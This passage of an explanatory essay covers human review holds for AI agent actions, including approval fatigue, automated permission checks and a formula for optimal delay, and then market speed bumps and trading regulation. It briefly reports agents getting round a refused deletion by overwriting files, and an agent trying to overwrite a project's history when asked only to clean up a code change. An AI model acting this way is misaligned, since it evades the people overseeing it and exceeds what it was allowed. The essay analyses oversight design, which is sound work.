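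Reviewers need a way to show the agent how much they are refusing. If someone refuses to let it delete a folder, it may try to overwrite the files instead. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest letting users choose between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Claude Code also limits retries. After its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to refer the decision to a person.

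### If nobody answers

Singapore's banks and India's draft rules have opposite defaults for held payments that nobody answers. Which default is better depends on how likely an unanswered action is to be harmful and on what each kind of mistake costs. Stopping is the cheaper default when

chance of harm × loss if it goes ahead > chance of no harm × cost of stopping it wrongly

Suppose 1% of unanswered actions are harmful. If an agent is about to delete a customer database, a wrong deletion costs $500,000 and a wrongly stopped one costs $100 of somebody's time. Proceeding then costs $5,000 on average and stopping costs $99, so the deletion should be blocked. If the agent is reordering printer paper, a wrong order costs $40 and running out costs $50. Proceeding costs 40 cents on average and stopping costs $49.50, so the order should go ahead.

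The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. If a reviewer normally answers within minutes when something looks odd, silence is evidence that the action is fine. This doesn't hold at three in the morning, when the reviewer is probably asleep, and an attacker can choose to act then. Actions that an attacker could profit from should therefore usually stop if no one answers.

But stopping too many harmless actions drives people to turn the stops off. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with its permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

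Stopping can also be dangerous. When Claude Code runs with no one to ask, repeated blocks end the whole process. That is sensible for programming, because half-written code rarely hurts anybody. But if an agent running a hospital's refrigerators followed the same rule, the medicines could spoil. A system like this needs a safe fallback, such as holding the last temperature a person approved while the request goes to a second reviewer.

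### How approval changes with practice

Approval fatigue means people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests, though this alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are harmless.

Anthropic tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Once in each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose, so people guarding real data may do better. But these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

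Two other studies cover longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. It covers 11,429 reviews and compares the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

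| Measure | Early | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers who blocked the dangerous command | About 17% early in a session | About 5% after 50 or more requests | Anthropic |
| Sessions in which users approved everything automatically | About 20% for new users | Over 40% by 750 sessions | Anthropic |
| Turns in which users interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% | Anthropic |
| Reviews that approved an agent's code | 30.1% | 36.8% | Yu and colleagues |
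| Median time until a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Yu and colleagues |

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate is therefore weak evidence of whether these users would catch a dangerous action.

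A longer wait doesn't guarantee a more careful review. The code reviewers took more than three times as long to respond in their latest reviews as in their earliest, but wrote about a fifth fewer comments. The code probably spent the extra hours waiting in a queue. Better code could explain both the rise in approvals and the drop in comments, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out. But approvals rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is hard to explain if the agents had simply improved.

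People also seem to misjudge how careful they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time.

### Making people think before they accept

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. La Rosa and Beretta's *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* describes three ways to do this, which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested in 2021. People had to wait some seconds for the AI's advice, commit to their own answer before seeing the advice, or ask to see it.

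In that experiment, with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. La Rosa and Beretta warn that people can also get used to such measures, and that the measures may backfire in urgent work such as some medical care.

Most holding periods start after the agent has proposed an action, when the reviewer has already seen its answer. For its most important decisions, a company could have the reviewer judge the case first. If an agent proposes refunding a customer $900, the reviewer could read the complaint and enter a fair amount before seeing the agent's figure. A reviewer who had entered $90 would then have a good reason to check the case again.

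Another remedy is to direct people's attention. Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT and a team at the consulting company Accenture tested this with 140 of the company's research professionals, Fortune (2024) reported. The participants wrote two executive summaries using text from ChatGPT, and a tool highlighted passages that might contain errors or omissions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three levels of highlighting and deliberately left some errors unmarked.

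MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which highlighting passages of text improved people's accuracy without significantly increasing the time they needed. A medium amount of highlighting made people examine the text without slowing them down much. However, people helped to produce the highlights, and a fully automatic tool might mark the wrong passages. Still, the experiment suggests that reviewers can improve without a long delay if they know where to look.

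### Choosing the moment

A stop can come too early or too late. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) distinguish speed (output per unit of time) from pace (how that speed is spread over time). An agent can work at full speed for most of a project and pause before the decisions that later work depends on.

One proposal is to judge each intervention by three measures: how long it delays the agent, how much human attention it takes, and how much opportunity for oversight it creates. Suppose an agent building an online shop has to choose a payment company. Pausing for the owner's approval would delay the agent and take some of the owner's attention, but it would also give the owner a chance to reject the choice.

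| When the agent asks | Delay | Attention | Opportunity for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before comparing the companies | 1 hour | 5 minutes | Small, since the manager knows too little to choose |
| After comparing them | 1 hour | 10 minutes | Large, since changing the choice costs nothing |
| When the shop is finished | None | 1 hour | Small, since a change means redoing two days of work |

The second option is best here, even though the third causes no delay. The measures also show why many short stops can be a poor choice. Sixty one-minute approvals delay the agent by only an hour in total, but they take an hour of somebody's attention and may ruin that person's concentration for the day.

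The paper is a vision paper based on a literature review and does not test these ideas. Only eight of its 20 sources are academic, and most of the 20 assume that developers write the code themselves. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses before important decisions with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards.

### If the reviewer cannot judge the output

A delay may do more harm than good if reviewers can't tell a good action from a bad one, because it slows work and can make a company feel safe enough to take more risk. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its real customer database only because an employee approves each command. If that employee catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, more than six in seven get through, and they do far more damage than they would have on test data.

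*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence of this false reassurance. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and another saw only the ten that a model had flagged, which included all seven. A third group set rules in advance for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

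The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. The third group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it saw. Yet all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between them.

Yan recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment, so the comparison of blocking rates is less reliable than it looks. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since about 90% of those asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But people's sense of control was clearly a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

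One reply is to stop the agent less often and choose the stops better. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so holding just those would mean eight stops in every 1,000 actions. People also push back more on bigger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. That difference may overstate how well users catch harmful plans, because a user may reject a harmless one simply to get a different design.

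Reducing the number of stops is probably not enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Yan's second group answered ten requests instead of 18 but blocked no more than the first group did. The remaining stops should therefore include a question the reviewer can answer.

The mistakes of Claude Code's automated check suggest that a delay could be used to ask users what they intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history. Software can detect that this is destructive, but only the user knows whether they wanted it. Most users can answer a question like "Did you mean to erase the earlier versions?" in seconds.

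Independent reviewers can also help if they catch different mistakes. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the planted commands, and the human testers caught only six of those, so adding another person to read the same commands would achieve little. Someone reviewing a payment should instead check it against separate evidence, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. A company can also plant fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did. If its reviewers miss most of them, it should restrict what the agent can do before considering a longer hold.

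Some delays work even when nobody can judge the individual case, because evidence arrives from elsewhere. Package cooldowns rely on this, and a bank could do the same with payments. Suppose a scammer persuades 20 people to pay into one account, and each has a 10% chance of realizing the mistake and reporting it within a day. If the bank holds all the payments for that day and cancels them as soon as anyone reports the account, it has about an 88% chance of saving everyone's money without reviewing each payment. This works only when the same harm threatens many people. If an agent is about to delete one company's database, no other victim will report it first, so the company still needs someone who can recognize the mistake.

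## Set the length of the delay

The longer a company holds an action, the more likely a reviewer is to find a mistake in it. But reviewers find fewer mistakes with each extra hour, because fewer are left, while the harm from waiting keeps growing. A hold should end when another hour would do more harm than it prevents.

### A simple rule

Suppose it costs *c* to hold an action for an hour. A fraction *p* of actions are harmful, and each of these causes a loss of *L* if it takes effect. With unlimited time, reviewers would catch a share *q* of the harmful actions, after *m* hours on average. Suppose also that they are equally likely to spot a remaining mistake in any hour, which makes the detection times exponential. After *T* hours, a share exp(−*T*/*m*) of the mistakes they would eventually catch is still there. That is 37% after *m* hours and 14% after twice as long. The expected cost of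 each action is

*cT* + *pL*(1 − *q*) + *qpL* × exp(−*T*/*m*)

The first term is the cost of waiting. The second is the loss from mistakes reviewers would never catch, which no delay can reduce. The third is the loss from mistakes they would have caught with more time. Extending the hold raises the first term by *c* per hour and lowers the third by (*qpL*/*m*) × exp(−*T*/*m*) per hour. At the best delay these are equal, so

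*T* = *m* × ln(*qpL* / (*cm*))

If *qpL* is smaller than *cm*, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the company shouldn't hold the action at all.

In a made-up example, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and would lose £5,000, holding a payment costs 10 pence an hour, and reviewers take six hours on average to spot a fraud. If they eventually catch every fraud, the best delay is about 12.7 hours. It cuts the average cost per payment from £5 with no delay to about £1.87, made up of £1.27 for waiting and 60 pence for frauds found too late.

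If reviewers would only ever catch one fraud in ten, a hold saves at most 8.3 pence an hour and costs 10 pence an hour, so no delay is worthwhile. If they would catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, the best delay is 45 minutes, which saves half a penny per payment.

| Share eventually caught | Average time to catch | Best delay | Expected cost per payment |
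|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 hour | 3.9 hours | £0.49 |
| 100% | 6 hours | 12.7 hours | £1.87 |
| 100% | 30 hours | 15.3 hours | £4.53 |
| 50% | 6 hours | 8.6 hours | £3.96 |
| 10% | 6 hours | None | £5.00 |

Faster review makes a hold both shorter and more useful, but a hold is pointless if review is too slow. In this example, the best delay is never longer than about 18 hours, and it drops to zero if reviewers need 50 hours on average.

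The company doesn't need precise estimates. Holding payments for six hours instead of 12.7 would cost £2.44 per payment, and holding them for 24 hours would cost £2.49, both about half the cost of no delay. A tenfold error in the fraud rate matters more, because if only one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the company should not hold payments at all.

### When the rule fails

The company should count only the hours when a reviewer is on duty, or end each hold shortly after a scheduled review. Otherwise, a 12.7-hour hold that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday ends before 7 a.m. on Saturday, perhaps before anyone has looked at the payment. Detection times may also be far from exponential. With malicious software releases, for example, people find most attacks on popular packages within days, but a few take much longer.

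The rule also treats each action separately, which is wrong when one fault causes many harmful actions. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day. It could lose £5,000 on one bad payment every day, or £5 million on one day in every 1,000, when a software error corrupts all that day's payments. The average loss is the same, so the rule gives the same delay, but the second pattern could bankrupt the company.

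Correlated mistakes can be easier or harder to catch. If one error produces 1,000 bad payments, and a separate reviewer for each takes six hours on average to spot the problem, the first reviewer will spot it after about 22 seconds on average and can cancel the rest. A much shorter hold would then be enough. But if the error also corrupts the records reviewers use, they may all miss it.

When a change could cause catastrophic harm, the operator should limit what a single change can do instead of relying on a longer hold. Suppose each change an agent makes to a power grid has a one-in-a-million chance of causing £5 billion of damage, and reviewers would catch 90% of the dangerous changes. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a hold of about 54 hours. Even a much longer hold would leave a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster per change, or about one in 1,000 per year if the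 agent makes 10,000 changes. If the true risk is ten times higher, the recommended hold grows by only 14 hours, while the remaining risk grows tenfold.

Finally, waiting can cause harm. A steady risk can be included in *c*. If a server has a 1% chance per hour of an attack that would cost £20,000, holding its security fix costs £200 an hour. If there is a 2% chance that the fix is faulty and would cause £10,000 of damage, a hold can save at most £200, so the company should install the fix immediately. Deadlines are harder to include because the cost jumps. Holding an invoice may cost almost nothing until 5 p.m. and £200 in late fees afterwards, so the review has to finish before then, even if the formula gives a longer delay.

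### How often should a market trade?

Economists have calculated the best interval between batch auctions in a similar way, by weighing the drawbacks of waiting against the benefits, though in this case the benefits don't come from anyone reviewing orders.

*What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* (Du and Zhu, 2016) models a market in which every trader's order is large enough to move the price. A fund that wants to sell 10,000 shares offers many of them today if the next auction is tomorrow, but only a few at a time if the next auction is a millisecond away, to avoid pushing the price down. Du and Zhu proved that the extra auctions don't make up for the smaller amounts traded in each, so the shares take longer to reach the people who value them most. But frequent auctions also let traders respond sooner to news.

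If news arrives on a fixed schedule and traders start out alike, the market should hold one auction each time news arrives. If news arrives at random, auctions should be more frequent, because nobody knows when the next one will be useful. The best number of auctions per unit of time is then at least

(*nα*/2 − 1/3) × *μ*

Here *n* is the number of traders and *μ* is how often news arrives. The number *α* is 1 if no trader has private information about the asset's value, and lower if some know more than others. With 100 traders, no private information and six pieces of news an hour, the formula gives 298 auctions an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The formula gives more frequent auctions when there are more traders, because each trader then affects the price less and has less reason to hold back orders.

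The best interval between auctions depends heavily on what counts as news. The E-mini futures contract, which about 9,840 accounts traded each day, should have 1,944 auctions a second if every price change counts as news. If only relevant news articles count, it should have 9.7 a second, which is close to the tenth-of-a-second interval that Budish and colleagues suggested.

Among 146 American stocks, the results ranged from thousands of auctions a second for Apple to one every few minutes or hours for some of the smallest companies. Zhu (2017) concluded in *Flash Crash Seven Years on* that any slowdown should start with small companies' shares and that there was no clear case for slowing the most heavily traded ones. Du and Zhu had to guess the number of traders in each stock, partly by multiplying the number of Nasdaq member firms by 50, so these frequencies are useful only as rough estimates.

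Fricke and Gerig (2015), in *Too Fast or Too Slow?*, modelled a different benefit of waiting: more investors arrive to trade in each auction. If the interval between auctions is very short, few investors take part and the price may be far from the asset's real value. If the interval is too long, the value changes before investors can trade. The best interval depends on how volatile the asset is, how heavily people trade it and how closely its value follows that of other assets. Fricke and Gerig estimated 0.2 to 0.9 seconds for a typical American stock.

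Their estimates changed. Later in 2015, in *Are ultra-fast markets harmful?*, Fricke gave one to three seconds for the largest American stocks. In the published version, *Too fast or too slow?* (2018), Fricke and Gerig favour a few seconds.

| | Du and Zhu | Fricke and Gerig |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part in each auction | Every trader | Only investors who have arrived since the last one |
| Benefit of waiting | Traders offer more shares at once | More investors meet, so the price is more accurate |
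| Cost of waiting | Traders respond later to news | The asset's value changes before people can trade |
| Best interval for heavily traded assets | Under a millisecond to about a second | A fraction of a second to a few seconds |

The first row probably explains much of the disagreement. In Du and Zhu's main model, all traders still take part when auctions are held every millisecond. They also discuss a market where some traders can take part only once a second. Ten auctions a second would then divide these slower traders into small groups, each of which would move the price more. The slower traders would prefer fewer auctions, and the fastest would profit from more.

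Du and Zhu also leave out what firms spend on speed, so their result for the E-mini isn't evidence that a tenth of a second is too long. Heavy sniping in a market is an additional reason to delay trades. Fricke suggests that investors could choose to give others a second or so to respond to their orders, which they can already do under continuous trading. He doesn't treat the estimates as an argument for compulsory auctions.

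### The half-second rule Europe dropped

A minimum resting time forbids traders from cancelling an order until it has been on the market for a set period. In September 2012 a committee of the European Parliament voted for a minimum of half a second, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *MEPs vote in favour of limits on high frequency trading* (2012). The proposal was part of MiFID II, a revision of the EU's main law on financial markets. Finextra's *European Parliament votes in favour of tougher rules to curb HFT* reports that it would also have stopped traders from modifying their orders during that time.

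The British government was then finishing Foresight, a two-year study of computer trading that weighed the costs and benefits of several proposed rules, including this one. The UK Government's *Foresight report on computer trading shows benefits to financial markets* describes the study.

The rule would make investors more likely to get the prices they see and make it harder for traders to mislead others with offers they never meant to keep. In *Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers*, written for Foresight, Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott simulated a market in which more and more traders switched to orders that lasted only a thousandth of a second. Trading slowed sharply, and prices that should have stayed near 50 spread out towards 1 and 100. When orders lasted longer, prices stayed closer to 50.

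But the simulated traders placed orders at random and did not react to the rules. Real market makers would know they could no longer withdraw outdated offers, and would protect themselves by widening the spread or offering fewer shares. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of long-lasting orders but leaves out the main drawback of making them compulsory.

Farmer and Skouras, in *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, estimated that cost for Foresight. A resting time works like an asymmetric speed bump in the wrong direction, because it delays the market maker's withdrawal but not the sniper's order. The annual loss is roughly

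number of trades × value of a trade × volatility × √(*T* / 2π)

where *T* is the resting time in seconds and volatility is the typical price change over one second. They assumed a billion trades a year in Europe, €20,000 per trade and a typical change of about 0.01% a second. With a one-second resting time, the loss is about €940 million a year, or 94 cents per trade. The square root comes from the way random price changes partly cancel out over time. Half a second would therefore still cost about €665 million, and halving the delay saves much less than half the cost.

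They considered a loss of anywhere from €100 million to €5 billion plausible. Snipers would reduce the loss by competing to act before the resting time ended, but large price jumps are more common than the formula assumes, which would increase it.

Farmer and Skouras called the rule "a terrible idea" unless other changes went with it. Their opposition is more persuasive because they wanted slower markets. They preferred auctions at random times, about once a second on average, which would delay buyers and sellers equally. They chose the one-second average by judgment rather than calculation.

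Foresight's academic advisers all doubted the rule. There was little direct evidence. In June 2009 the currency platform EBS began requiring offers in its five main products to last at least 250 milliseconds. Its owner said this had prevented a major flash crash, but nobody had studied the effects.

Kay Swinburne, a member of the European Parliament, said the half-second rule was "unlikely" to survive the negotiations, according to WatersTechnology's *MEP Says No to Minimum Resting Times*. The European Parliament's *Markets in financial instruments. Recast* (2014) summarizes the compromise it adopted in April 2014, by 574 votes to 23, which omitted the rule. The compromise required exchanges to have circuit breakers, and required countries to let exchanges set cancellation fees according to how long an order had lasted. A fee discourages very brief orders but still lets a market maker cancel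 when prices jump. Farmer and Skouras had also thought fees would work better than a fixed limit.

SOMO's *How Europe failed to regulate high frequency trading* calls the final rules a success for lobbyists and complains that their definition of high-frequency trading covers over 90% of traders. Lobbying may well have weakened the law, but there were good reasons to drop this particular rule.

### Vary the delay with the risk

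A single delay for every action is usually too long for most of them and too short for a few. In the payment example, where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the formula shows that a hold is worthwhile only if the possible loss is more than £600.

| Payment | Chance of fraud | Loss if fraudulent | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 to an ordinary supplier | 1 in 1,000 | £500 | None |
| £5,000 to an ordinary supplier | 1 in 1,000 | £5,000 | 12.7 hours |
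| £50,000 to an ordinary supplier | 1 in 1,000 | £50,000 | 26.5 hours |
| £5,000, with 90% recoverable afterwards | 1 in 1,000 | £500 | None |
| £5,000 to a well-known supplier | 1 in 10,000 | £5,000 | None |
| £5,000 to new bank details | 1 in 100 | £5,000 | 26.5 hours |

These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that reviewers eventually catch every fraud and that waiting always costs 10 pence an hour. It makes sense to hold larger payments longer only because much of the cost of waiting, such as inconvenience, doesn't grow as fast as the possible loss. If the cost of waiting rose in proportion to the payment, the best delay would be the same for payments of any size.

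An action's reversibility depends on how much loss remains after someone has tried to undo it. Making an action reversible is often less disruptive than holding it. If the files an agent deletes stay in a bin for 30 days, the agent can keep working and people have a month to notice a mistake. This doesn't work for confidential data sent outside the company, so those transfers still need a hold.

New kinds of action should have longer holds because nobody has good evidence that they are safe. A company can shorten the hold as evidence accumulates. Skipping the hold on a £5,000 payment is justified only if the chance of fraud is below about one in 8,300. If the risk is stable and the payments are independent, the company would need about 25,000 payments in a row without fraud to be 95% confident of that, so twenty good payments to a supplier prove very little by themselves. The company can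 get evidence much faster by phoning the supplier to check its bank details, but it should restore the longer hold if those details change.

### Emergency exemptions

An exemption makes sense when waiting is likely to do more harm than acting, as with the security fix above. Cancellations, pauses and cuts to spending limits also need an exemption, because delaying them would repeat the mistake of the minimum resting time.

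But attackers can also claim that their requests are urgent. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, 1% of legitimate actions are real emergencies, and every attacker claims an emergency. Then about one in 11 of the actions exempted from the delay is harmful, roughly 90 times the rate among all actions.

Emergency requests therefore still need a check, but a faster one. The company can list in advance what counts as an emergency and have a second person on call who must confirm the facts independently before the action goes ahead.

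The exemption should also cover only what the emergency requires. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a website, an engineer may need to take one page offline immediately, but can usually wait for a normal review before redesigning the login system. Someone should review each use of the exemption the next day, and temporary permissions should expire automatically. If staff expected to use the exemption for 1% of actions but use it for 20%, the ordinary hold is probably too long, or people are calling routine work urgent to avoid it.

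## Stop participants from going around the limit

Participants can get around a delay by calling routine work urgent. Traders and companies can also take their business somewhere that has no delay, and the fear of losing customers discourages exchanges from imposing one at all.

### Two exchanges, one delay

Suppose two exchanges each earn $50 million a year. If both add a delay that makes trading cheaper for investors, people trade more and each exchange earns $60 million. If only one adds it, fast traders take their business to the other.

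| | B has no delay | B adds a delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no delay** | A earns $50m, B earns $50m | A earns $80m, B earns $30m |
| **A adds a delay** | A earns $30m, B earns $80m | A earns $60m, B earns $60m |

A and B each earn more without a delay, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay fast and earn $50 million, although they would earn $60 million if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies whose purchasing agents compete for the same scarce goods face a similar problem if one holds its agent's orders for a day and the other doesn't.

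An authority can change the outcome by charging exchanges that have no delay. With a charge of $25 million a year, such an exchange's income would fall from $80 million to $55 million if the other exchange has a delay, and from $50 million to $25 million if it doesn't. Adding the delay would then be more profitable in both cases.

The example assumes that the slower exchange loses customers. If protection from sniping leads to better prices, it could gain them instead.

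### What exchanges earn from selling speed

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) begins with how American stock exchanges make money. In 2015 the average trading fee was 0.01 cents a share for each side of a trade, or one cent per 100 shares. Fees are low because every exchange can trade every stock and brokers can easily compare fees, so an exchange that charges more loses business at once.

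Exchanges earn much more from selling speed than from trading fees. Only Nasdaq can rent out space next to its computers, and that space doesn't help traders in a race on the New York Stock Exchange. Nasdaq once offered four levels of this service, and the most expensive cost about ten times as much as the cheapest for an advantage of roughly two microseconds. In 2015, the three main exchange groups earned an estimated $675 million to $790 million from fast connections and data, several times what they earned from trading fees. By 2022, they probably earned $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion from fast connections and data.

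The exchanges can't take all the snipers' profits, because a trading firm that finds the price too high can make its offers on another exchange. In the model, with at least three exchanges and six fast firms, the exchanges together get at most 30% of those profits.

### Would a batching exchange win?

The model includes investors with private information as well as snipers. Suppose ordinary investors make ten trades for every two six-cent jumps in a share's value. Everyone learns of one jump at the same moment, and one investor knows about the other in advance. Under continuous trading, the market maker loses money on both jumps, so it needs to earn one cent a share on each ordinary trade to cover its losses. With batching, it loses only to the informed investor, so 0.55 cents is enough. A batching exchange competing with continuous ones could charge each side nearly 0.2 cents a share, about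 20 times the average fee in 2015, and still cost investors less.

In the model, a batching exchange takes all the trading. Its success would last only until a rival copied it, because competition between the two would drive their trading fees to zero and neither would have a speed advantage to sell.

Suppose sniping is worth $100 million a year and two exchanges serve seven equally fast firms. In the model, the exchanges can then earn at most about $33 million combined from speed, so assume they earn $15 million each. If only one exchange switches to batching, it earns at least $86 million.

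| | B trades continuously | B batches |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades continuously** | A earns $15m, B earns $15m | A earns nothing, B earns $86m |
| **A batches** | A earns $86m, B earns nothing | Both earn nothing |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here each exchange is tempted to slow down, while the exchanges as a group prefer the race. They can keep the race going if each expects the others to copy it quickly if it switches to batching. At an interest rate of 5%, $15 million a year forever is worth $300 million today. Exchange A would have to be the only batching exchange for nearly four years to earn that much.

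A newcomer has no such income to lose and only has to recover its starting costs. IEX is estimated to have raised over $100 million before it became an exchange. A newcomer earning $86 million a year could recover that in about 14 months. If it saw only a 50% chance that the SEC would approve its design, it would need about two and a half years of those earnings to make the risk worthwhile.

Budish and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage one exchange to adopt batch auctions first, without forcing all exchanges to do so. Regulators could forbid other exchanges from copying it for a year or two, much as American drug regulators protect some medicines that can't be patented. They could also make approval cheaper and more predictable. In 2019 the SEC invited new market designs for rarely traded shares, including batch auctions. It signalled that it might stop other exchanges from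 trading the shares listed on an exchange that adopted one of these designs.

The record partly fits the model. Large exchanges have not switched to batching, and the American proposal that dealt most thoroughly with sniping came from the small Chicago Stock Exchange, which earned little from speed. Sniping costs investors about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, so they have little reason to organize against the speed race, even though the total is roughly $5 billion a year in shares alone. Budish would still bet that exchanges will eventually adopt batching.

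But nobody has tested the model's boldest prediction, that a single batching exchange would take most of the trading. IEX, which protects only some orders, has about a 3% share, according to the federal appeals judge Rosenbaum (2026) in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Real brokers also don't always send orders to the cheapest exchange, because some exchanges pay them rebates.

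The model also relies partly on the American rule against trading at a worse price than another exchange displays. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports that the SEC wants to abolish the rule. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, says an SEC official expects that to happen in early 2027. Other exchanges could then ignore a small newcomer's better prices, though brokers would still have a duty to seek good prices for their customers.

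### Who leaves when one exchange slows down

Brolley and Cimon (2018), in *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery*, modelled a delay that also affects traders who have done their own research. If a trader learns something that will raise a share's price by five cents once everyone knows it, and two exchanges offer the share at one cent above its current value, the trader makes four cents a share on the fast exchange. On the delayed exchange, there is a 60% chance that the news gets out while the order waits, the market maker raises its price and the trader makes nothing. This reduces the expected profit there to 1.6 cents a share.

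Informed traders therefore go to the fast exchange, where market makers lose more money to them and widen the spread. The delayed exchange keeps the less informed investors and can offer them a narrower spread.

The two versions of the paper differ on whether the delay is good overall. In the 2018 version, it makes people better off if many traders could become informed and worse off if few could. The published version, *Order-Flow Segmentation, Liquidity, and Price Discovery* (Brolley and Cimon, 2020), concludes that it makes people worse off overall. It also finds that an exchange with a conventional rival adds a delay only if its market share is low. The exchanges that have tried a delay fit this pattern.

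In the 2018 model, the length of the delay also depends on who owns the exchange. An independent exchange chooses a short delay to avoid losing too many customers, but an exchange whose owner also runs the fast exchange chooses the longest delay possible, because traders who leave still trade with the same company.

The disagreement with Budish and colleagues about where people would trade comes mostly from a difference in who the delay affects. Their batches are too short for private information to become public, so informed investors have no reason to avoid them. An exchange that wants to stop sniping without driving away other traders should therefore keep its delay as short as possible.

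WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reported that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) fought IEX's application to become an exchange, arguing that IEX's delay broke the rules, and later proposed the same 350-microsecond delay for NYSE American, a small exchange owned by the NYSE's parent company. The delay began on 24 July 2017, according to Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump*.

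NYSE American's delay lasted little more than two years. In the shares of companies listed there, the exchange's share of trading fell from 12.1% in the first half of 2017 to 11.5% with the delay. The average spread rose from 2.1% to 2.9% of the share price, and the number of shares on offer at the best price fell by more than half. The exchange explained in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019) that the delay had not led any company to show interest in listing there or traders to send it more orders. It had hoped to attract large investors who trade at the midpoint between the best prices (NYSE, 2019).

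These figures are poor evidence that the delay widened spreads. NYSE American had also replaced the human market makers on its floor with a fully automated system, and it withdrew several order types when it introduced the delay. The NYSE also blamed the loss of the market makers and planned to bring them back. The exchange did not compare its shares with similar ones elsewhere.

The exchange's market share, which is more informative, hardly changed, so there is little sign that traders left, as many did from TSX Alpha. But traders also had no reason to move to the exchange, since the delay was symmetric and investors who wanted protection for pegged orders could already get it at IEX.

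### Fees and taxes on fast trading

Authorities can make a limit harder to avoid by applying it to a whole country. In April 2012 Canada's investment industry regulator began charging trading firms for every message they sent to an exchange, including cancellations. It wanted to recover the cost of supervising them. A firm couldn't avoid the fee by moving to another Canadian exchange, though it could trade shares of some of the same companies in New York.

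Even a limit that is hard to avoid can slow the wrong people. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that after the change, the number of messages fell by 30% and spreads widened by 9%. The fee reduced activity as intended, but it fell heavily on market makers, who constantly update their offers.

France introduced a tax on fast trading in August 2012. Firms that changed or cancelled more than 80% of their orders within half a second paid 0.01% of the value of the orders above that threshold. The tax applied only to firms operating in France, and it exempted market making. Many of the fast firms that traded French shares were in London, so the tax raised almost nothing.

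Italy's version of the tax, from 2013, covered trading on the Italian market wherever the firm was based, so firms couldn't avoid it by moving abroad. It charged 0.02% on orders changed or cancelled within half a second, but only on the portion above 60% of all orders. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 orders of €10,000 each in a day and cancels 900 of them within half a second. It pays tax on 300 orders, or €600. If it waits slightly more than half a second before each cancellation, it pays nothing. Firms could also avoid paying by staying under the 60% threshold, and this tax too exempted market making.

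### Who may impose a delay in the United States?

American exchanges need the SEC's permission to delay orders, and rivals can challenge its decisions in court.

| Proposal | Which messages wait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEX, 2016 | All incoming orders, for 350 microseconds | The SEC approved it |
| Chicago Stock Exchange, 2017 | All except those of qualifying market makers, for 350 microseconds | SEC staff approved it, the commissioners suspended the approval, and the exchange's new owner withdrew the plan |
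| Cboe's EDGA exchange, 2019 | Orders that would trade immediately, for up to 4 milliseconds | The SEC refused in 2020 |
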